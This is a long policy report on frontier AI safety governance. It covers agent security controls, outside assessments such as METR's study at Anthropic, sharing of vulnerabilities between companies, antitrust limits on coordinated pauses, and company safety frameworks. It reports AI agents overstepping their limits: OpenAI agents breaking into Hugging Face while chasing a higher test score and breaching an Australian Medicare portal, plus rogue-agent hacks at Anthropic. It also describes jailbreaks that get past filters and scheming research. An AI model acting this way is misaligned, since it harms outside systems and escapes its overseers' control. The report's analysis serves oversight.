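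The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026) describes controls at four layers: the model, the system around it, the software that manages the agent's memory and steps (the harness), and the agent's tools. Developers can train the model to give its owner's instructions priority over a stranger's. They can also add classifiers that recognise many attacks, or set limits the agent cannot override, such as blocking its access to certain files. The Forum advises against relying on detection alone.

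The brief includes a simple, fixed rule that an agent may have any two of three abilities, but not all three. These are seeing private data, reading content from strangers and sending information out, and an agent that can do all of them is especially risky. If Heron runs an email assistant that reads the whole inbox, including messages from strangers, Heron could let it write only to approved addresses. Hidden instructions might still confuse the assistant, but it could not send the user's private messages to an attacker. It would also be less useful, since it could not reply to a new customer.

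Fixed limits have another advantage now that models are becoming harder to monitor. A properly built block on outgoing messages works whether or not anyone can follow the agent's reasoning.

In 2025 the Forum listed human approval among the ways to control what a model does, but the brief warned a year later that some users click through approval requests without reading them, which creates an illusion of oversight. People also cannot check every output when many agents work at once. The brief suggests that routine steps could run without approval, with a person asked only about important or uncertain ones. Many agent security problems still had no standard tests.

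### A list of options without a required level

*Frontier Mitigations* is a useful catalogue of what the leading companies have tried, especially for a developer new to the field, and the Forum is frank about what goes wrong with each method. But the Forum does not say how many harmful requests may get through, how long a safeguard should withstand expert testers, or which combination of safeguards is enough. A company could therefore adopt a weak classifier and some refusal training and correctly say that it uses common industry practices. The Forum's biology brief makes no claim about an ideal combination, and its cyber report says that its list is "not prescriptive."

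The Frontier Model Forum says the right safeguards depend on the model and how people get access to it. For example, a company that publishes a model's weights has fewer options than one that offers the model online. Developers also have different budgets and technical constraints, and face different attackers. These are good reasons not to require the same safeguards in every case.

The Forum's reasons for variation are weaker reasons for having no required level of performance. A standard could state the result and leave the method to each company. For instance, it could require that a skilled team with a set number of hours fail to get dangerous help from the complete system. A company releasing weights would have to pass with only the protections that still work after the model is downloaded. The Forum also lists companies' "target levels of residual risk" as a reason for variation, but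 the purpose of a shared minimum would be to limit that choice.

The practical objection to a minimum standard is that safeguard test results depend heavily on the testers' skill and methods, and the Forum lists standard ways of testing safeguards as work still to do. A minimum that companies could meet by hiring weak testers would be worse than none. Companies could still start by reporting comparable figures, such as how many hours a named outside team needed to get around the safeguards.

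The report also leaves out company security, risk governance and safety culture, partly because the Forum published a separate brief on security practices in 2024. These subjects still affect whether safeguards work. Someone who stole Heron's weights could run the model without its classifiers and access controls, and a well-tested safeguard does little good if a manager can switch it off to meet a launch date. A company's estimate of residual risk should therefore include the chance of theft and of internal failure.

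The Frontier Model Forum had listed no revised edition among its publications by the end of July 2026. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that AI progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that dangers now appeared earlier, during development. AISI offered to help developers establish best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, but it did not seek to impose requirements either.

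## What outside assessors are asked to check

Companies have no shared standard for how well safeguards must work, so the public depends on someone checking each company's claims about its own models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives three reasons to bring in an outside assessor: to confirm the company's own assessment, to test its claims by a different method, and to supply expertise it lacks.

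### Confirming the company's work

An assessor asked to confirm a company's work accepts the company's method and checks whether the company applied it properly and drew the right conclusion. The most direct check is to repeat a test. Suppose Heron solves 48% of a set of laboratory problems, and its developer has promised extra safeguards at 50%. The assessor would need a nearly identical version of Heron, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which the Forum admits are often hard to get. A second score of 58% would cast serious doubt on the claim that Heron is below the threshold. A second score of 48% would show that the result is reproducible, but not that these problems are the ones that stop real attackers.

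To find out whether a test measures the intended ability, the assessor has to review its design. For example, the assessor might ask whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. The assessor needs documents for this review, but not access to the model. The review helps most while the company can still change the test, and it can't catch faults that appear only when the test runs.

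An assessor can also review the whole argument, from the evidence to the decision to release. To do this, the assessor needs the company's risk analysis, test results, assumptions and thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum lists mistakes to look for, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. But a reviewer who only reads documents may learn how safeguards are supposed to work without learning how they perform under attack.

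METR (2026), for example, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI automating AI research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of its model, which METR considered weak evidence because of the sample size, the framing and the level of detail in the questions. A finding that a company hasn't supported its conclusion doesn't show that its model is dangerous.

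### Testing the claim by another method

An assessor can instead design new tests rather than use the company's. The Frontier Model Forum gives METR and Apollo Research as examples. METR has its own tasks for measuring whether models can do AI research, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, meaning that a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. A security specialist might give Heron different tools and find that it can break into a network it could not breach in the company's tests.

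The Forum says a representative version of the model and existing documents may be enough for this work, though a version with less safety training can help. A conclusion is more credible if several assessors reach it by different methods, because they are less likely to have made the same mistake.

Outsiders can also try to defeat the safeguards. They need the model with its protections switched on, the company's rules about what it should refuse, and a list of known weaknesses so they don't spend time rediscovering them. A successful attack proves that there is a gap, but a team that finds none in 40 hours may have missed one. The Forum warns that the most dangerous methods may be discovered only after release, when many more people are trying.

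### Supplying expertise the company lacks

Few AI companies employ many virologists or nuclear engineers. Heron's developer might hire biosecurity specialists to work out which steps would-be attackers fail at and to write tests for those steps. The specialists need a clear assignment and enough information about Heron to make the tests relevant. Some of the specialist knowledge is classified, which is one reason to involve government testers such as CAISI, the US Commerce Department office that tests AI models.

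This can make the company's assessment much better, but it gives the public no independent check, because the specialists work for the company's testing team and the company decides what to conclude from their results. When a company says it "worked with outside experts", readers should find out whether those experts helped write the test or judged the claim.

### Conditions and discretion

The Frontier Model Forum says a good assessor uses rigorous methods, is open about the limits of those methods and knows the relevant risk well. Assessors must also keep information confidential and, before receiving it, show that they can protect it. The Forum advises companies to provide "only the minimum information necessary" and to protect training data and model weights. It says reviewers of a whole safety argument should have enough time for a thorough analysis, but does not specify how long that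 is.

The Forum says less about independence. It wants assessors to have independent judgement, but sets no rules on who pays them, whether they may own shares in the company, or how soon they may take a job there. It also allows a company's own staff, who are not third parties in the ordinary sense, to carry out open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently separate from the team that did the original tests.

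The guidance also applies only "where appropriate", and it recommends repeating tests "where feasible". The Forum says it is describing what its members do or have considered, since no standards exist yet. Flexibility makes some sense because there are few qualified assessors, and testing models far below any threshold would waste their time. But the Forum does not say when an outside assessment would be inappropriate, so a company could decide that it never needs one and still be following the guidance.

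Companies use this discretion. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic declined to let AISI, the British government's testing institute, examine Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although it had given government researchers earlier systems during development. Neither side said the relationship was over. The Forum's report would not have required Anthropic to agree to the test or explain its refusal.

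### A proposal for auditing whole companies

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose much more demanding audits in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. For this, they would get deep access to non-public information, including model internals, training processes, records of decisions and interviews with staff.

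The auditors would examine the company as a whole because tests of a model's public version reveal little about the risk of theft or about harm from the model's use inside the company.

Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to state how much confidence it deserves, using a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors have more access, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company more broadly. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

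Labels like these would help readers because reviews by the same organisation can differ greatly, even when a headline such as "METR reviewed Anthropic" would be accurate for both. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. At about the same time, other METR staff were finishing an eleven-week study inside the company.

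An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the assumptions behind a conclusion and withdraw it when those assumptions no longer hold. If an auditor approves Heron in March and the company connects it to a powerful new tool in April, the approval might lapse until someone reviews the system again. Automated monitoring would track fast-changing parts of the system, while deeper reviews would take place periodically and after major releases or serious incidents.

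To protect independence, auditors would disclose financial ties, work under standard contracts and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A supervisory body would be able to revoke an auditor's accreditation, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for financial auditors in the United States. (SAFA, the planned industry standards body, could take on part of this role by certifying auditors.)

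| | Frontier Model Forum | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | The company | Apparently still the company, but with rules to stop it shopping for a lenient auditor |
| What the assessor examines | Mainly a model, its tests and its safeguards | The whole company, including security, internal use of models and decision-making |
| What the public gets | No set rule | A summary or redacted report, while the board, executives and sometimes regulators get the full one |

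Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that might carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have some stake in the idea. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the more basic objection that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies do not make standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly prove or disprove, and there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. This is a strong argument against expecting an auditor to certify that a company is safe, but it matters less for factual questions, such as whether a company followed its own policy or whether its public statements match its internal data.

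### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In 2026, METR studied one such factual question, how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic had said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher.

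The METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team drew on about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that METR also saw forecasts for a future model. METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to the models themselves. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its AI models for the work.

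The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
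| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times the old pace, a company makes nearly two years' worth of progress in one year. The 95% interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, so it understates the total uncertainty. All the estimates are for well-specified tasks with easily graded results, and METR was unsure how far they apply to other work. Most but not all of the team agreed with the overall judgement.

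METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Taken literally, this means that if the pace had doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

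Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but a 12-fold speedup does not necessarily conflict with a doubling of overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that research also needs computing power for experiments, so speeding up only the people helps much less. In Cotra's simple model, doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast (the square of the algorithmic speedup), and perhaps ten times as fast once they had used up the easier ideas. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report.

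Readers cannot check much of this themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to Cotra, METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are also missing.

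Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. Withholding them has a real safety justification, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the danger worse. A company would also want to withhold them for commercial reasons, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

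METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know where the gaps are. METR also disclosed that, midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable. It disclosed too that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

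### How the two approaches fare

METR's study would score well on the Forum's criteria because the assessors were experts, used their own methods and protected confidential information. But those criteria don't rule out a company redacting most of the important evidence or canceling part of the study. The advice to share as little as necessary is also poorly suited to an investigation like this one, because assessors may need to see a lot before they know which evidence matters.

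METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, shows the value of broad access. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could say this because it had read the private report and seen other internal data. Cotra went further, concluding from METR's main study that Anthropic had crossed its policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

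The study comes closer to what Brundage and colleagues propose. METR examined the company's research as a whole, used non-public information and disclosed a conflict of interest. But METR did not fully control the scope, since Anthropic could drop the check on computing power. It was also a single study of a fast-changing subject. However, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says a METR team has begun to receive "employee-like access", which could make repeated checks easier.

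Their proposal also allows redacted reports, so it would not necessarily have given the public more to read. The main difference is that other people would see the full version, but most of them would be the company's own directors and executives. A regulator would see it only "in some cases." Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report. A simpler safeguard would be to let someone outside the company decide which redactions are justified.

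METR refuses payment but is still not fully independent, because it needs companies to give it access. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR admitted that the need for good working relationships had affected its judgement, including how readily it contested redactions. After the Anthropic study, it noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on the companies they evaluate, and it has also engaged SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. More auditing firms will face the same problem as companies hire them to meet a White House deadline of 31 December 2026. Assessors could be more critical if they had a guaranteed right of access and did not need to be invited back.

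## How rival companies share warnings and report incidents

An outside assessor may spend weeks looking for a weakness that a rival company already knows about. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum can share such knowledge through a private channel, under an agreement they signed in March 2025. The Forum has published little about what goes through the channel.

### What the agreement covers

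In July 2023, the founding companies gave the Forum the task of building such a channel, and reaching an agreement took about 20 months. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, experts and lawyers from the member companies spent the year or so before the announcement settling what rivals could exchange and what legal protection they needed. In the meantime, the Forum took the simpler step of helping to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse.

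The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or ways to poison a model's training data
- threats, meaning attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission, including who might be behind them
- capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help with CBRN weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously

Only member companies receive the information, although the Forum's original mandate also included governments and other interested groups. In February 2026 the Forum planned a trial with other frontier developers. In May it was still working on that expansion and exploring what it could appropriately share with governments.

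The Frontier Model Forum says its legal and technical systems keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Recipients may use a warning only for purposes related to safety or security. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including better safeguards, model evaluations and plans for responding to incidents. A company could therefore use a jailbreak reported by a rival to improve its own filter, but presumably not in advertising about the rival's weak safeguards.

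The agreement is voluntary, and the Frontier Model Forum describes it as enabling companies to share, which suggests that a member can keep a discovery to itself. Outsiders can't check the exact terms. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page links to three public documents about the channel, but not to the agreement itself.

Companies probably find some of the three kinds of information much easier to share than others. A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, and a company loses little by describing one it has already fixed. But a company that tells rivals its unreleased model has a dangerous new ability also tells them how far ahead it is.

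### One warning from discovery to response

Suppose a tester at the company that makes Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, finds a wording that gets past the model's biology filter in 60 of 100 attempts. The company first fixes Heron, then confirms that the discovery counts as a vulnerability under the agreement. Its lawyers remove anything rivals should not see, such as customers' names or the launch date of the next model. The company then sends the examples and a description of its fix to the other members through the Forum's channel.

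A rival's safety team tries the examples on its own model, and 40 of 100 succeed. The team trains its filter on them and tests again with new variations, of which only 3 in 100 get through. It also saves some examples for testing future models. The agreement permits all of these uses. The rival has mostly closed a gap that it might otherwise have discovered only after an attack.

The rival could also do nothing. None of the Forum's public documents mentions a duty to act on a warning or a check on whether anyone did. Developers outside the Forum, such as xAI and Mistral, would not hear about the problem through this channel, even if the same words worked on their models.

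Sharing is also risky, because a collection of working jailbreaks would be very useful to a thief. This is a good reason to keep the details secret and limit how many people see them.

### Results without numbers

The Frontier Model Forum reported in its February 2026 *Progress Update* that its members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which are requests in biology or cyber security that could have a good or a bad purpose. It hoped to say more about these resources later in the year.

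In May, the Forum said that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms." None of its examples was a warning about a dangerous new capability, which is probably the hardest kind of warning to share.

Neither document has figures, and the Frontier Model Forum's annual report only restates the agreement and says a mechanism exists. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many warnings the members exchanged, how quickly they sent them, or whether one company supplied most of them. They also can't tell how many warnings led to a fix, or whether anyone held back something important.

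It makes sense for the Forum to keep the details of a particular jailbreak secret, but that doesn't explain the lack of aggregate figures. The Forum could publish some without helping attackers, such as the number of warnings in each category, the typical delay between discovery and sharing, and the share of warnings that led at least one recipient to change something.

Other industries have older and larger systems. Banks share cyber threats through FS-ISAC, an information-sharing centre with thousands of member firms. In US aviation, pilots and air traffic controllers can report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes identifying details and puts reports in a public database. The aviation regulator generally does not use these reports to punish the people who sent them. Meserole told Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* (2026) that the Forum's channel complements established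 sharing centres.

The Forum cannot simply copy the aviation system. It has only six members, so they could often guess which company had sent an anonymous warning. A published jailbreak would also help attackers, unlike a report about a confusing runway sign. But the aviation system shows that people will report their own mistakes to a neutral body, and that the public can learn from the results.

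### A threat the members share

The companies have come together particularly quickly over the threat of adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a "student" model on the outputs of another company's stronger "teacher" model without permission. Companies also distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

For example, a copier might ask Heron hundreds of thousands of difficult science and programming questions, save the answers, and train a new model to produce similar ones. The copier can reproduce more of Heron's ability if it collects more answers and has more computing power for training. A model's written reasoning is especially useful to copiers because it shows how the model reached an answer. Developers usually hide the full reasoning from users, but copiers try to extract it.

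The safety concern in the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) is that the student model may gain Heron's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier then releases the student openly, anyone can use it, and Heron's developer cannot monitor its users or close their accounts.

Distillation is hard to detect because an honest user may behave the same way. A researcher might ask a model thousands of science questions, and a teacher might ask it to explain its reasoning. Toner (2026) told a US Senate hearing in April that one common use of distillation today is to create synthetic training data. The Forum acknowledges this problem and says it does not want to discourage legitimate use.

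Google and OpenAI each published warnings about distillation on 12 February 2026, and Anthropic published one on 23 February, the same day as the Forum's brief. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that by April the three companies were using the Forum to share information about attempts to copy their models. Sharing could help if a copier spreads its questions across several companies so that none of them sees the whole pattern. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, welcomed the arrangement as a strong first step.

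The companies also have a commercial reason to cooperate against distillation, since a copied model can take their customers. The safety concern may still be valid, but success against distillation would be weak evidence of how freely members share information that might embarrass them or help a rival.

Sharing warnings about copying attempts also raises an antitrust question. If Heron's developer tells rivals how to recognise an attempt, each rival can still decide for itself how to respond. But if all six agreed to refuse service to a particular company, they might be jointly shutting out a competitor. When Meserole asked Congress for clearer antitrust guidance, he added in a footnote that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

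### Sharing, reporting and responding

People often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum argues in its May 2026 brief that confusing them leads to badly designed systems. The last column of this table applies the Forum's definitions to Heron.

| | When it happens | Who is involved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | All the time, often before any harm | Developers, researchers, governments | Heron's developer tells rivals about a new jailbreak |
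| Incident reporting | After an event that meets a set definition | Usually a company notifying an authority | It tells a regulator that Heron broke into an outside network |
| Incident response | As soon as someone identifies an incident | The company's own teams, with outside help if needed | It shuts Heron down, repairs the damage and looks for the cause |

Sharing depends on trust, and companies would tell each other less if telling a rival about a near miss automatically required a formal report to a regulator. The Forum therefore wants governments to keep voluntary sharing separate from formal reporting, and to leave minor events and early warning signs to the voluntary system. It also warns that overly broad definitions of an incident could produce so many reports that officials might miss the serious ones, while vague definitions would lead companies to report inconsistently. Officials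 also need the staff and procedures to act on the reports they receive.

These are reasonable points, but each also suits companies that would prefer to report less. If minor events stay in a private channel, a regulator may not notice that the same small failure has happened at four companies. The Forum also wants reporting deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis, but victims and officials often need to know about a break-in long before anyone understands its cause. A better rule would require a short notice immediately and a full explanation later. California's law on frontier AI already sets deadlines for reporting critical incidents.

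### OpenAI's incidents in 2026

Several incidents at OpenAI in 2026 tested these ideas. In one, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had set out to attack Hugging Face. The agent was trying to get a higher score on a cyber security test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

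Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to law enforcement. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI connected the activity to its own testing only days later. Hugging Face therefore handled the early response without knowing where the attack came from. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause training. Kahn (2026) noted in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that OpenAI gave details in August of a two-week pause and new security controls.

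OpenAI went on to publish many more cases, and a later *Fortune* article counted 19 by 16 October, most of them from May or June. *Information Age* reported that an OpenAI agent had also breached an Australian portal for Medicare data in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable."

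Public disclosure by one company has a big advantage over the Forum's channel because everyone can learn from it, including smaller developers, researchers and customers. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing so many embarrassing cases. But a company that discloses voluntarily chooses when and how much to disclose. Australian officials could not investigate the breach of their portal, or warn anyone it affected, until someone told them.

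There is no public evidence that the Forum's channel played any part in these incidents. As of September, the Frontier Model Forum's list of publications included no notice about any of them. OpenAI may have warned the other members privately, and a warning sent through a confidential channel would leave no public trace. The agreement appears to allow such a warning, since its capabilities of concern include cyberattacks and model autonomy.

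A private warning would still not have reached Hugging Face or the Australian government, because neither is a member, but it might have helped Anthropic or Google check whether their own agents could escape from a test in the same way. Anthropic paused some of its training after hacks by rogue agents, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

### What competition law allows

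OpenAI and Anthropic each decided on its own to pause training. If they had agreed to pause together, they could have faced a serious problem under competition (antitrust) law.

US law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, as illegal whatever the justification. They judge most other cooperation by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

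Safety does not automatically count as one of those benefits. In a 1978 case, a society of engineers defended its ban on members competing on price by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy" of antitrust law, as *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recounts. The paper also points out that competitors can still lawfully work together, for instance to share useful knowledge or develop new products.

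This is why sharing a security flaw is much safer than agreeing to delay a product. A rival that learns about Heron's jailbreak still decides for itself what to build, when to release it and how much to charge. Customers get a safer product and lose nothing. If the two companies agree to hold back their next models for six months, customers lose the competition between them for that time.

The risks in this table are rough estimates, since a court would look closely at the details.

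| What Heron's developer does with a rival | Effect on competition | Likely risk under US law |
|---|---|---|
| Shares a jailbreak | Each company still makes its own decisions | Low |
| Develops a common safety test | Little, unless the test shuts out smaller companies | Fairly low |
| Tests the rival's unreleased model | May reveal the rival's plans | Depends on the precautions |
| Exchanges launch dates | Makes it easier to avoid competing | High |
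| Agrees to delay a model | Ends competition over who releases first | Very high |

Legal uncertainty may discourage even useful cooperation. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested the safety of each other's models, but only those already released. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a suggestion that antitrust concerns may hold companies back from testing unreleased models together, though commercial secrecy could explain the limit just as well. *AI & Antitrust*, a 2021 article by Hua and Belfield, examined how cooperation between AI developers could also conflict with European competition law.

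### Whether rivals could agree to pause

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that companies do more than exchange warnings. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause certain work and notify the other companies, which would pause related work too. They would resume only after meeting agreed safety conditions. In one version, companies pause voluntarily under public pressure. In others, they agree in advance to pause, rely on a shared auditor or follow a legal requirement. Alaga and Schuett saw antitrust law as one of the main obstacles.

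The case for such a scheme is that a company that stops alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. In July 2026, senior staff from several AI companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. Anthropic had already raised the idea of a coordinated and verified pause, and Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent it.

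The dispute became practical on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together and asked the government to make talks between companies legally possible. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four AI subscribers sued the four companies, claiming they had made an illegal agreement that would give subscribers less for their money, according to Huamani's AP report, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

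The plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down together, not to a company slowing down by itself. That distinction makes the Forum's channel relatively safe legally. The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement, because four executives supporting an idea in public is weaker evidence than a contract or a secret meeting.

US officials have shown little sympathy for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), gave his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek one while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in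 *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

Companies have also had little official guidance. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, three months before the Forum's members signed their agreement. The agencies asked for ideas on a replacement in February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026), and accepted comments until 21 May. In April the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief said he wanted America to be an AI "giant" without companies breaking the rules on sharing information and working together, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

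The Justice Department took a more useful step on 8 July, when it restarted its business review letters. A company can describe a plan and ask for the department's view before going ahead (Morrison Foerster, 2026). In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust experts about an exemption (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most opposed one, but many wanted guidance, and several suggested these letters. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that reduce competition. Another thought that even the case for guidance should not rest on weighing lost competition against safety, because antitrust agencies are not equipped to judge that trade-off.

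The experts' preference makes sense for most of the Forum's work. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. A letter could settle, for example, whether members may test each other's unreleased models if only safety staff see the results. It would be much less likely to approve a private agreement to stop releasing models, which is the one form of cooperation the September proposal needed.

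## How the shared guidance compares with each company's own policy

A private agreement to pause would be legally risky, so each company decides for itself whether to hold a model back. The Frontier Model Forum's reports describe the options and survey what its six members do. A company's own framework sets the thresholds, specifies who decides and governs releases.

The Frontier Model Forum began its series of technical reports in 2025 to explain current practice and support work on standards. It noted that companies agreed on the broad structure of a safety framework but differed significantly in how they implemented it. A reader can therefore learn from the reports what a typical framework contains, but needs the company's own policy to find out what should happen to a particular model.

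### Who writes the rules and who can change them

| | Forum guidance | A company's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The Forum, with experts from its members | The company |
| Content | Common practices, options and open questions | Thresholds, planned safeguards and decision-makers |
| Binding force | None | The company's own promise, which some laws now reinforce |
| Who can change it | The Forum | The company |
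| What happens on a breach | Nothing, since it imposes no duties | Mostly an internal investigation |

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, for example, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has assessed a risk properly and whether it can go ahead. They also propose policy changes, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

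Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach anonymously. The company must investigate, update its board every quarter and promptly notify the board of any confirmed breach that materially affects safety. It can choose whether to tell the public. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

Anthropic (2026) describes four lapses it found when reviewing the policy's first year. In one, the company finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. In another, some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it deserves credit for publishing them. It then extended the testing interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed work. The change may well have been an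 improvement, but it also shows that a company can respond to missing its own deadline by extending it.

Other members' decision-making has also drawn criticism. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, publishes the *AI Safety Index* twice a year. A 2026 edition recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its internal Safety Advisory Group, and finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without senior executives' agreement.

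### The six frameworks side by side

The next table mostly uses clauses that the Frontier Model Forum quoted in June 2025. The Anthropic row uses Anthropic's July 2026 policy instead, and the Google and Meta rows also include additions that the Future of Life Institute reported in 2026. Google, Meta and OpenAI have updated their frameworks since the Forum's report, so some of the older wording may no longer be in force.

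| Company | Main risks | Test for going ahead after a model crosses a threshold | What the company compares the model with | If a rival releases a similar model without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | CBRN, cyber, automated AI research | Safeguards "appropriately mitigate" the risks | Public research and existing tools | No separate clause quoted, but the rival's model may count as an existing tool |
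| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Leaders judge that the benefits justify the risks | Mainly absolute risk, though marginal risk can help justify a decision | Can rely on marginal risk, with board and Trust approval if it plays a major role |
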